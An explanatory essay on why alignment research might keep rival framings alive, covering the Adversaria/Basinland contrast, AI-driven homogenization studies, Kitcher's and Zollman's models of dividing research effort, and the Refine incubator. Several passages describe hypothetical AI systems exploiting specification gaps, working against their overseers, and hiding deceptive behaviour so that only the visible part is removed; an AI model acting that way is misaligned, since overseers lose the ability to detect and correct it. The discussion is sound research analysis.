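# Practices for keeping rival framings alive in alignment research

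## What a framing is and how alignment research comes to share one

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want. They agree on roughly that much, but on little else. Some think the hard part is defending against a capable system that works against its overseers. Others think it is finding training methods that reliably produce a well-behaved system. Each view is a framing, a way of posing the problem that defines what the difficulty is, which concepts describe it and what would count as a solution.

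A field can settle on one framing because people tried the others and they failed. It can also settle early and by accident, because newcomers learn from the same few mentors, apply to the same funders and put their questions to the same AI assistants. Researchers worried about this have proposed several ways to prevent it. Funders can pay for different lines of work. Researchers can think a problem through alone before they consult an AI assistant, or ask the assistant for rival ways of posing it. Laboratories can give AI research agents different starting points, and people who disagree can run tests together under agreed rules. These practices all aim at framing pluralism, where several rival framings each have enough people, money and attention for someone to develop them.

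The definition of alignment is itself open to dispute. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a talk in October 2025 that Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. The write-up defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want, then lists what that leaves open: which humans, on what topics, and what "want" means. One commenter rejected the definition, arguing that parents do not want a child to do as they say forever, and that alignment might be better posed as building a good relationship between people and AI systems.

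An agenda is a programme of research that a person or group pursues, usually within one framing. It is narrower than a framing, which can include many agendas. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a neural network performs. Singular learning theory, as Irving and Lau describe it, relates a model's internals to the data that shaped them. The two agendas use different mathematics, but people working on them may share the belief that the way to catch a misbehaving model is to look inside it.

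Alignment is also preparadigmatic, meaning it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. The word comes from "paradigm", the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared framework of a mature science. Irving and Lau describe alignment as a young field with fuzzy core concepts, unfinished definitions and no widely accepted argument for whether its central problem is easy or hard. A shared framing lets people in such a field build on each other's work, as it does in a mature science, but nobody has yet shown that the framing is right.

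### Adversaria and Basinland

Irving and Lau adapt an example from cryptography that shows clearly how far a framing directs research. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in, depending on which unproved assumptions about hard problems are true. In Algorithmica, computers can efficiently solve any problem whose answers are easy to check, so cryptography is impossible. In Cryptomania, strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel. Three more worlds lie between these two. Impagliazzo's list made it clear which open questions separated the worlds and how much depended on the answers, and he did not ask anyone to choose a world.

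Irving and Lau propose two such worlds for alignment, as extremes.

In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training and deployment push a system to score well, and a capable system will find and exploit any gap between what its designers specified and what they meant. If it is also smarter than its overseers and has any incentive to get round them, good behaviour on average offers little assurance, because safeguards have to hold in the worst case and a single weakness can be fatal. Partial solutions are dangerous because they make people feel safe. The strategy that fits this world is to take more time, develop a far deeper science of intelligence, and keep deployment coordinated and restricted behind strong information security.

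In Basinland, alignment is hard, but nothing is working against the developers. A basin, in the mathematics of changing systems, is a region where a process reaches the same end point wherever in the region it starts, as rain that falls anywhere in a valley runs to the valley floor. Training has many basins, and some of them end in well-behaved models. If developers can start near enough to a good one, automated methods and AI systems themselves can bring a model the rest of the way. Some error is tolerable, and partial solutions add up. Developers can therefore take an engineering approach, in which they work out what distinguishes good basins from bad, build tools that steer training towards the good ones, and combine imperfect safeguards so that each covers gaps in the others. Monitoring still matters, because Basinland is, in Irving and Lau's phrase, "not safe, only non-adversarial".

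Suppose a team finds a training method that removes most of a model's deceptive behaviour. A researcher who believes in Basinland treats the method as one component of a solution and looks for another to cover the remaining deception. A researcher who believes in Adversaria has to ask whether the method removed the deception or only the part that overseers could see, and may regard wide adoption as a step backwards. Both have read the experiment correctly, but they disagreed about what would count as a solution before the team ran it.

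Nobody knows which world is the real one. Irving and Lau add that the way people train and deploy AI may help to determine it, so the answer may not be fixed yet. They advise researchers to sharpen the questions whose answers would distinguish the two worlds, such as under what training regimes capable systems develop robust rather than fragile alignment. They also advise favouring techniques that would be useful in either world. Interpretability is one of their examples, because it can both inform worst-case defence and help to map basins.

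Disagreements of this kind can last a long time. Irving went on to co-found Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligent systems. In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he traced one dispute back to 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, believed that if you train a model on good behaviour and then scale it up, the good behaviour will generalise. That is close to the Basinland view. Irving expected some kind of break between human-level and superhuman systems, after which none of the training data would be a reliable guide.

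Irving's favourite illustration is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. It had learned fairly well to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but when the team trained it on poetry too, it produced racist poems. Tom Reed, the interviewer, raised the obvious objection that Sparrow was a weak model and that a much more capable one would surely apply the lesson to poetry as well. Irving partly agreed. He said generalisation may well improve as models do, but not dependably enough to justify relying on it as much as people do now. By his account, years of much better models have not settled the dispute.

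### Mentors, money and employers

If evidence does not settle which framing people hold, other factors will strongly influence it. Adam Shimi, who ran a research incubator at the company Conjecture, described one such factor, mentorship, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He observed that almost every attempt to produce more conceptual researchers, who formulate the problem and possible solutions rather than run experiments, relied on mentorship by existing ones. Shimi did not object to mentorship itself, but he argued that learners absorb "built-in ontological commitments", assumptions about what the problem is made of, along with skills. By the time newcomers are good enough to propose a different approach, their mentors have already shaped how they see the problem.

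Shimi described SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, as an accelerated PhD that produced more people for existing agendas. He also thought that AGI Safety Fundamentals, a popular introductory course, was strongly shaped by one researcher, Richard Ngo. Shimi was launching a rival programme when he made these judgements, and he offered no measurements to support them. Still, apprentices in any field tend to adopt their teachers' approach, and it would be strange if alignment were an exception.

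Funders and venues can also push researchers toward a shared framing, without teaching it. A reviewer can judge a proposal with a familiar framing fairly quickly, but when the framing is unfamiliar, the reviewer must assess it as well as the work. According to Shimi, the Alignment Forum, an online venue for the field's research, gave even established researchers little feedback and newcomers almost none. Feedback came mainly from other researchers, and beginners usually did not know any. Even Refine, the incubator Shimi designed to get around this, planned to have established researchers judge the results and to help participants apply for grants.

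Irving and Lau remark that well-posed problems motivate scientists, and a new framing has few to offer. They estimate that alignment has received a few thousand person-years of work so far, most of it on a handful of approaches. This is part of the case for the Alignment Project, the funding programme behind the conference where Irving spoke.

Employers also sort people. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he distrusts generalisation more than many people at the AI companies do, and tentatively suggested that "evaporative cooling" might explain the difference. The phrase usually describes a group whose doubters leave, which raises the group's average confidence even though no individual has changed their mind.

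All of this is testimony from people with views of their own. A field could end up with a handful of approaches because mentors, funders and employers squeezed out the others, or just as easily because people examined the others and judged them inadequate. A count of person-years cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Similar assistants

One route to convergence has been studied experimentally. Researchers in every field now question a small number of AI systems, which tend to give similar answers because their makers train them on overlapping data. The worry is that this leads to homogenization, where a group's ideas become less varied even when each person's ideas improve.

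Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, made the worry concrete with an experiment that used GPT-4, now an old model. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, to have the option of requesting one three-sentence story idea from the model, or to have the option of requesting up to five. Of the writers who had the option, 88.4% used it at least once. A separate group of 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had had help.

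Raters scored the stories of writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, fitness for publication) than those of people who wrote alone. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while high scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how alike the stories were. They converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average embedding of the other stories in the same condition, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.871 points, and access to five raised it by 0.718. The stories of unaided writers spanned 8.10 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The stories also moved closer to the particular ideas the model had supplied. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social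 dilemma, because each writer does better by taking the help but the group produces a narrower set of stories. Writers can't detect this narrowing from their own stories alone.

A single experiment on very short fiction would be weak evidence for a claim about research. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 later studies that compared people working with generative AI to people working without it. The peer-reviewed conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small effect of d = 0.334, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. If both sets of similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen score from the AI-assisted work would exceed one from the unassisted work about 59 times in 100, compared with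 50 if AI made no difference. The effect held up when they varied their assumptions, and publication bias did not explain it.

Homogenization was stronger when people looked for ideas within a defined problem than when the task was nearly unconstrained. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the examples of proposing ways to improve public transport and listing creative uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using the AI, and a small effect in published essays and artworks from before and after the tools spread. Both findings depend on few studies, and Dolan reports them as tentative.

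Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, thinks this effect carries over to research in general, which would include alignment. Looking for a hypothesis is much more like improving public transport than like finding uses for a paperclip, so research should be among the tasks where the effect is strongest. Adhikari adds that peer review cannot repair the damage, because reviewers have nothing different to choose if the submitted papers have already converged. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, likewise list convergent thinking among the harms to expect when researchers hand much of their work to AI agents. Both papers support their claims about convergence with argument rather than measurement.

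The inference warrants caution. The story writers were online volunteers with no stake in the topic, while an alignment researcher may have held a view for ten years. The mechanism is also less clear than the word "anchoring" suggests. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creativity, the evidence does not establish a single mechanism linking one person's fixation on a suggestion to the loss of diversity across many people's work. The loss may also depend on how people use the tools. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, a follow-up to Doshi and Hauser's experiment, story plots from ten deliberately different AI personas could preserve variety.

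The largest gap is that in tasks like these the experimenter poses the problem and measures how far the answers vary, while the concern about framings is how the problem gets posed. The effect on answers (d = 0.334) is some reason to suspect a similar effect on how people pose problems, but the tasks did not measure that.

### Counting methods and counting framings

The same gap opens up when anyone tries to put a number on diversity within alignment research. The most explicit attempt so far comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They set nine AI agents to work in parallel on one alignment problem and wanted to know whether the agents were drifting towards the same ideas. They had Anthropic's model Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of method, such as distillation, data filtering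 or changes to the loss function, and then calculated the Shannon entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of ideas in category i, and H is the idea entropy in bits. A higher H means the ideas are spread more evenly across the categories.

If nine agents have one idea each and the ideas fall into nine different categories, each category has a 1/9 share and contributes (1/9) × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.352 bits, so the entropy is 3.17 bits. If five of the ideas fall into one category and the other four each have their own, the shared category contributes (5/9) × log₂(9/5) ≈ 0.47 bits and the other four contribute 1.41 bits together, for a total of 1.88 bits. If all nine ideas fall into the same category, the entropy is zero.

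Bits are not very intuitive, so it helps to raise 2 to the power H, the number of equally full categories that would have the same entropy. That number is 9 for the even spread and about 3.7 for the crowded case, even though the crowded case uses five categories. Entropy is a better guide than a plain count because it reflects this crowding.

What entropy cannot register is anything outside the categories. The problem that Wen and colleagues gave their agents was weak-to-strong supervision: train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans who must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A single score measures success, namely how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a properly trained strong model the method recovers. Nine agents in nine families of method would reach the full 3.17 bits. Sort the same nine ideas by framing and the entropy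 is zero, because every one of them accepts the same account of the difficulty and the same measure of success. No agent in such a set-up is going to report that the real trouble is a strong model with a reason to mislead its teacher, which is where a believer in Adversaria would start. (Wen and colleagues do not pretend otherwise. Part of their case for automating well-specified problems is that it would free people for "vaguer, riskier bets".)

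Human organisations can show the same pattern, with a fair amount of variety in their techniques but much less in their framings. Irving says in the 80,000 Hours interview that Anthropic trains its models' character mostly by explaining values to them, with a few hard rules, while OpenAI writes many more rules and puts more weight on deference to humans. Despite these differences in method, he describes the overall plan at both companies, and at Google DeepMind, as some version of the same mixture: train a good character, have AI systems help to supervise AI systems, and watch closely for trouble.

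Nobody can yet make that second tally precisely, because it needs an agreed list of framings, which a preparadigmatic field does not have. For example, the entropy would depend on whether the reader who wanted a good relationship with AI was counted as offering a separate framing or a variant of Basinland.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about practices that might keep framings apart varies widely in how directly it bears on alignment. Direct tests within alignment research count for most, but there are few of them. The experiment with nine agents is one, although it measured variety of method rather than variety of framing. Experiments in other fields, like Doshi and Hauser's, can establish cause and effect through random assignment, but their people and tasks may differ greatly from those in alignment. Simulations are less direct still. A programmer gives simulated scientists rules for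 choosing what to work on and watches what the community discovers. This can show that a mechanism would operate if the assumptions held, but not whether they do hold. Other claims, like Shimi's about mentors or Adhikari's about peer review, rest on argument alone, so a reader can judge them only by the reasoning and the author's knowledge of the field.

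## When a research community gains from backing several framings

If most researchers in a field think one framing is more likely to be right than its rival, each of them has a good reason to work within it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) argued that choices that make sense for each researcher can still be bad for the group as a whole. Later work builds on this argument or attacks it.

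Kitcher begins with a fable about chemistry in 1787. Defenders of the older theory held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry did without it. In the fable, the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon one day, when an experiment reverses the figures. Perfectly rational chemists would all back phlogiston in the morning and Lavoisier soon afterwards. Kitcher thinks a ruler who controlled the chemists and cared about the truth would call this a bad use of them, because with the evidence so close, some should have been working on the less favoured theory throughout.

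Kitcher thinks a research community can gain from backing rival views even when the evidence strongly favors one of them. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no available force could move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher judges that geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

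A researcher who thinks framing A is more likely to be right may still sensibly work on framing B, but only because other people are already working on A.

### Sixty researchers, two framings

An invented example shows how much a community can gain by dividing its researchers between framings. Sixty researchers can each work on one of two framings, exactly one of which is right. Framing A is right with probability 70% and framing B with probability 30%. If n people work on the right framing, they solve the problem with probability 1 − e^(−n/20). People working on the wrong one achieve nothing. The first 20 people on the right framing bring the chance of success to 63%, the next 20 raise it to 86%, and the last 20 raise it only to 95%.

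If everyone works on A, the community succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.950 = 0.665. If 38 people work on A and 22 on B, the probability is 0.7 × 0.850 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.795. Those 22 people add 20 percentage points to the community's chance of success by working on B, but would add only 7 by working on A, because 38 others already work on it.

The split comes from a formula that Kitcher derived for returns of this shape. Let N be the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ the prospects of the two options, and k the rate at which extra people help (here 1/20). The best number to put on the likelier option is

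$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

At this point, one more person would add the same amount on either side. In the example, that means 38.5 people on A. Dividing the community is better than putting everyone on A whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. For sixty people, this holds until A is about 95% likely to be right. At odds of 70 to 30, however, a community of fewer than about 17 should put everyone on A, so a very small field may be right to concentrate.

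Two programmes also take more effort to run than one, since people have to follow and translate each other's work. In the example, the split stays ahead of putting all sixty researchers on A until coordination uses up about 20 researchers' worth of effort. The best division of the remaining effort succeeds with probability 0.671 if 41 researchers' worth is left, but with probability 0.663 if only 40 is left, just below the figure for all sixty on A. How much effort coordination takes in practice is a separate question.

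The result is much more fragile if a framing needs a minimum number of people. Suppose a framing yields nothing until 45 people work on it, and follows the same curve from there. Sixty researchers are too few for two such groups, and the 38/22 split now fails for certain because neither group reaches 45. Putting 45 on A and 15 on B gives 0.626, and the best plan is to put everyone on A, which gives 0.665. With ninety people, two groups of 45 would give 0.895, compared with 0.692 for putting everyone on A. Kitcher found the same pattern with a smoother curve, on which progress is slow until a critical mass of people is working on the framing. The case for several framings therefore depends on whether a field has enough people to meet the minimum for more than one. In alignment that minimum is hard to guess. One person can set out a new framing in an essay, but turning it into experiments that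 outsiders can check takes many more people.

Kitcher treats rival theories separately from rival methods, because a community that unites behind a false theory has wasted its effort. He gives a value of u₁ to everyone having worked on the true theory, −u₁ to everyone having worked on the false one, and a smaller value u₂ to having divided the labour and found out which is true. At 70 to 30, concentration is worth (0.7 − 0.3)u₁, or 0.4u₁ on average. Division is worth pu₂, where p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. If p is 80%, division wins as long as settling the dispute is worth more than half as much as having been right all along. (Kitcher had closer odds in mind, which favour division more strongly.)

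### Whether ambition divides the labour

Researchers who follow the likelier framing all choose A. Kitcher suggests that less noble motives might do better. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on the successful framing has an equal chance of being the winner. With all sixty on A, each has a 1.11% chance of winning. The first person to switch to B would be the only one working on it, with a chance of 0.3 × (1 − e^(−1/20)), or 1.46%, so that person switches and others follow.

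In the example, the researchers settle at 52 on A and 8 on B, where nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is 0.747, a little over three-fifths of the way from 0.665 to the best possible figure. Ambitious researchers leave B short of people because anyone who joins the many already on A gets an equal share of A's chance of success while adding very little to it.

The need for a critical mass can keep this process from starting. If B needs at least ten people to yield anything, someone who switches alone has no chance of the prize, so nobody does. Ten who switch together would each have a 1.18% chance, which is slightly better than staying. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who changes direction and takes the students along, and he accepts that this treats "local autocracy" as a virtue. Mentors and employers can draw a field into one framing, and on this account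 they could also lead a group out of it.

The mechanism works only if someone awards the prize fairly, which is difficult in alignment because reviewers find unfamiliar framings hard to judge. A modest prejudice against the minority framing is enough to cancel the incentive to switch to it. If researchers expect a success within B to earn the prize only three times in four, the first person to switch from A sees their chance of winning drop to 1.10%, so nobody leaves A.

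The researchers in Kitcher's model also know each approach's odds of success and how many people are working on it. He defends this as an idealization of the rough sense scientists have that an approach is crowded or neglected. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue, according to a project page titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes such models behave quite differently, so the models cannot support the claim that rewarding whoever comes first produces the best division of labor. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* objects on more practical grounds that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult, so institutions have to plan whom they train and recruit.

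People who disagree about the odds can still agree on an allocation. The table gives the chance of success for four allocations, first if A is the 70% framing and then if the community has the odds backwards.

| People on A / B | A is 70% likely | A is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 0 | 0.665 | 0.285 |
| 52 / 8 | 0.747 | 0.508 |
| 38 / 22 | 0.795 | 0.722 |
| 30 / 30 | 0.777 | 0.777 |

If a community misjudges the odds, it loses more than half its chance of success by concentrating on A, but about a tenth by splitting 38/22. This is probably the more useful part of the argument for alignment, because believers in Adversaria and Basinland would never agree on a figure like 70%.

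### How sharing results can fix a mistake

Unlike real researchers, those in Kitcher's model never learn anything that changes the odds. Much of what real researchers learn comes from each other, and Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with a "bandit" model, named after the slot machine. A gambler with two machines can find out which pays better only by playing them, and a turn spent on one can't be used to test the other.

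In Zollman's version, the gamblers are medical researchers. They have an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. In each round, researchers above 0.5 test the new treatment, while those below 0.5 use the old one and so produce no evidence about the new one. Researchers then see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. The simulation ends when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new treatment is better, or when everyone has gone back to the old one, because no further evidence can then arrive.

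An example with four researchers shows how sharing results can lead a group to abandon a better treatment. The researchers assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment being better, and only the two above 0.5 test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests come out mildly against it. Each result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of getting two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Once all four researchers have seen both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody is above 0.5, so nobody tests the treatment again and the group never learns that it is better. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another test, giving the group another chance to find out.

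All four in this story update correctly on real data, but the group goes wrong because they all see the same unlucky results at the same time.

Zollman then ran 10,000 simulations for each of several patterns of communication. In a cycle, researchers form a ring and see only the two people beside them. A wheel adds one member whom everyone can see, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone. Researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often. Those in the complete network found it least often, but they were much faster. Among six-person groups, four of the five most reliable networks had so few connections that removing any one would have split the group in two. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a highly connected network as in a sparse one.

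Sparse communication works here by keeping bad luck local. It keeps good news local too, which is why it is slow.

### How often this happens

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit was usually absent. Zollman had set the success rates at 50% for the old treatment and 50.1% for the new. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising the new rate to 51% cut the cycle's advantage over the complete network to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage.

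The advantage of limiting communication also shrinks as the number of researchers grows. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, those in the complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results, found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Those in the cycle, where each sees only two neighbors' results, found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. A field that needed its answer by a certain date would be foolish to wait almost a hundred times as long for a gain of less than one percentage point.

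Limited communication helped only when inquiry was hard, that is, when there were few researchers, little data in each round and options of nearly equal merit. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, but they point to related models where it does. For example, a well-connected community can do better than a sparse one if researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse.

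Alignment looks like a hard case by these standards. It has few researchers, and years of experiments have not settled the dispute that Irving dates to 2018 or 2019. That is some reason to take Zollman's worry more seriously in alignment than in a large field with decisive tests. But these models match any real community only loosely, as Rosenstock and colleagues stress, and nobody can look up where a field falls in their parameter range. Zollman (2025), reviewing the research since then, calls the relationship between network structure and belief quite complex.

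Even in hard cases, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than limiting communication between researchers. Some researchers can keep investigating an option that looks unpromising, and a community can require more data before it drops one. Either measure prevents a premature choice while letting everyone use all the evidence. The abstract of their preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), was blunter and called decreased connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation".

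Zollman's result survives in part. A community still needs to test the alternatives for long enough before it agrees, which Rosenstock and colleagues say holds in all the models they discuss. Restricting communication is only one way to keep the alternatives going.

### Variety that gives way to agreement

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a community can maintain a division of labour by limiting information or by having members with extreme beliefs, who take more persuading. Either method works alone, but when they are combined the division never ends and the community fails to reach the truth. He concluded that the goal is transient diversity, in which people pursue different approaches long enough to test the alternatives and then come to agree.

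Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, doctors disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused them. An influential 1954 study appeared to show that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and research on the bacterial theory largely stopped. The study was wrong, but Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not overturn it until the 1980s. A few researchers who had never heard of the study, or had refused to believe it, might have saved decades. But a profession that still divided its effort equally between the two theories today would be harming patients.

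The case for permanent variety is stronger when the problem keeps changing. In *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil model people who learn from one another while the best action can change. If everyone takes the action that is best now, they are slow to notice when it no longer is, and fast communication makes this more likely. This may apply to alignment, since a framing that fits today's models might not fit systems much more capable than their overseers. That would be a reason to keep a small group working on a minority framing after most of the field has agreed on another, though hardly a reason to divide the field equally forever.

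Cailin O'Connor, one of Zollman's critics above, returned to the subject with Jingyi Wu in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023). They reviewed the ways of producing diversity that modellers had found and considered which were desirable. In the simulations, a community can benefit from such unattractive features as stubborn members, mild confirmation bias, moderate distrust between groups, and even a dominant group that ignores what marginalized colleagues report. All of these slow agreement, so the community tests the alternatives for longer.

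O'Connor and Wu don't recommend confirmation bias or stubbornness as ways to keep several framings alive. Both help in small amounts, but larger amounts split a community into camps that never agree, and there is no safe way to prescribe the right amount. They also don't recommend ignoring colleagues, which is unjust regardless of its effect on discovery. They reject a general limit on communication because it would needlessly slow work on easy problems and violate a norm of openness that science relies on, but they make an exception for short periods of isolation. For example, four teams that produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately before comparing their results, which made it less likely that one team's mistake would spread to the others.

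O'Connor and Wu recommend that funders coordinate, putting most of their money into the most promising work and reserving some for less promising alternatives. Researchers who take the unpopular option run a greater risk of finding nothing, so fairness may require compensating them. Where experts cannot agree on which option is promising, a lottery among the acceptable proposals would spread the money without settling the question. O'Connor and Wu also favour recruiting researchers from more varied backgrounds and giving more support to work that the field has overlooked because of who did it.

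O'Connor and Wu's last proposal, that companies should have to share their findings, applies directly to alignment. Wu modelled a community in which one group reads everyone else's results but withholds its own. That group reached the truth more often than the others because it saw all the evidence and they saw only part. AI companies that study alignment are in much the same position when they keep results to themselves. They would lose some of their advantage by sharing, and O'Connor and Wu suggest allowing them a period of exclusive use so that they still have a reason to do the research.

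### A check against real papers

All the evidence so far comes from simulations and argument. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, studied actual published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared each claim with a large robotic experiment that had measured the same effects independently of the literature. A claim counted as replicated if the experiment showed an effect in the same direction. Across 51,292 claims, 55.6% replicated, against 50.3% expected by chance.

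The main analysis covered 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that had a consistent effect in the robotic data. For each claim, Danchev and colleagues measured how centralized its community was, meaning how much a few authors dominated the papers about it. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralized community were 0.36 times the odds for claims from the least centralized (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). If a claim from the least centralized community had a 70% chance of replicating, one from the most centralized would have about a 46% chance.

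Findings were also more likely to replicate when the papers reporting them were more independent of each other. Going from the lowest to the highest independence score multiplied the odds of replication by 6.31 for having different authors, by 6.30 for using different methods and by 5.53 for citing different papers. These effects overlap heavily. When Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, centralization and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the others.

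Pairs of papers with shared authors also agreed more often (98.9%) than pairs without shared authors (88.9%). This could be because teams repeat mistakes from their earlier papers or because their members are reluctant to contradict themselves.

This is good evidence that agreement within a close group deserves less trust than the same agreement between strangers, but weaker evidence that decentralization causes better science. Outside laboratories may prefer to study effects already known to be strong, which would have replicated anyway. The study also concerns whether answers were right when every team had posed the question in the same way. For alignment, it supports having several independent groups test a result like the training method that seems to remove deception, but it doesn't show that those groups should hold different framings.

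### Framings that disagree about success

The models also start with a fixed list of options. Kitcher's formula depends on the ratio of the two prospects, so it gives nearly the same split when both framings may be wrong. If A has a 50% chance of being right, B has a 20% chance, and there is a 30% chance that neither is right, the best allocation is 39 to A and 21 to B. This gives a 0.559 chance of success, compared with 0.475 if everyone works on A. No division between A and B helps in the remaining 30% of cases, which require a third framing that nobody in the example is assigned to look for. O'Connor and Wu acknowledge the same gap in bandit models, which cannot represent new theories. They add that some problems require people to keep exploring an approach they know to be inferior, because it leads to a better one. Such problems need more variety than a bandit model would recommend.

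In the simplest models, researchers working on one option learn nothing about the other. Alignment framings overlap more, since people who believe in Adversaria and people who believe in Basinland can both use progress in interpretability. To the extent that the same work is useful under both framings, a field can maintain both without dividing its researchers.

The most serious omission from these models is disagreement about what counts as success. Kitcher assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect", and the gamblers in a bandit model all measure payoffs the same way. Believers in Adversaria and Basinland may disagree about whether a result is a success, as with the training method that removes most of a model's deception. Sharing all their data would then not be enough to bring them to agreement.

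Kitcher's general statement of the problem allows scientists to have different goals and standards, but he then assumes they share both to make the algebra easier. Later modellers who allowed several standards at once found that the usual conclusions about how scientists divide their labour no longer held. The 0.795 in the worked example also depends on shared standards, since it is the probability of an event that both camps would have to recognise when it happened.

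A field without an agreed standard still has reason to back several framings, and if anything has less basis for putting everyone on one. But transient diversity is supposed to end once tests have shown which option is better, and researchers who disagree about what counts as passing a test can't tell when that has happened.

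## Funding and training people to pursue different agendas

Kitcher's models assume that people are ready to work on any framing. A real field has to find, train and pay those people, including some who might propose a new framing. Alignment researchers have tried to do this with a small incubator for newcomers and a large grant programme for academics in other disciplines.

### Refine

The most direct attempt was Refine, an incubator that Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker. Shimi wanted people who would start their own research agendas, so he modelled Refine on startup incubators.

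If specialist mentors pass on their assumptions about the problem along with their skills, a mentor with no agenda to teach should pass on fewer assumptions. Conjecture used the term "generalist mentor" for someone who understands alignment well enough to see the value and the flaws in almost any approach. Refine had one generalist mentor, Shimi himself. He also thought good candidates were ruling themselves out because they believed they had to read all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. He considered the field broad but shallow, and thought a newcomer could start with a few key ideas.

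The programme opened with two weeks of reading and debate. One week covered the history and philosophy of science, and the other covered the epistemology of alignment, roughly the question of how anyone could know that a proposed solution works. Over the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly proposed an idea, then discussed with Shimi what it assumed, where it failed and what was interesting about the failure. If the discussion opened up a promising direction, the participant pursued it; otherwise, they wrote the idea up and began another.

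Shimi chose five people for Refine. Two already had deep contact with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it. Before the programme began, its reading group covered essays by five established alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. So Refine tested whether people who had encountered the existing framings could move away from them with the right kind of help, and it never tried people who hadn't encountered them.

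A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi assessed it in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its target alone.

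He was happier with much of the rest. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, met many researchers and became more productive. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. In the leaving survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

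Shimi blamed the shortfall on recruitment, selection and the programme itself. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied much of the field, and he admitted that no linguist or sociologist would have applied through them. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start at once, could generate their own ideas, could tolerate the strain of independent research and could learn from mistakes. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these. He wished the programme had started with explicit exercises, a tour of the state of the art and an attempt to find flaws in existing accounts of alignment.

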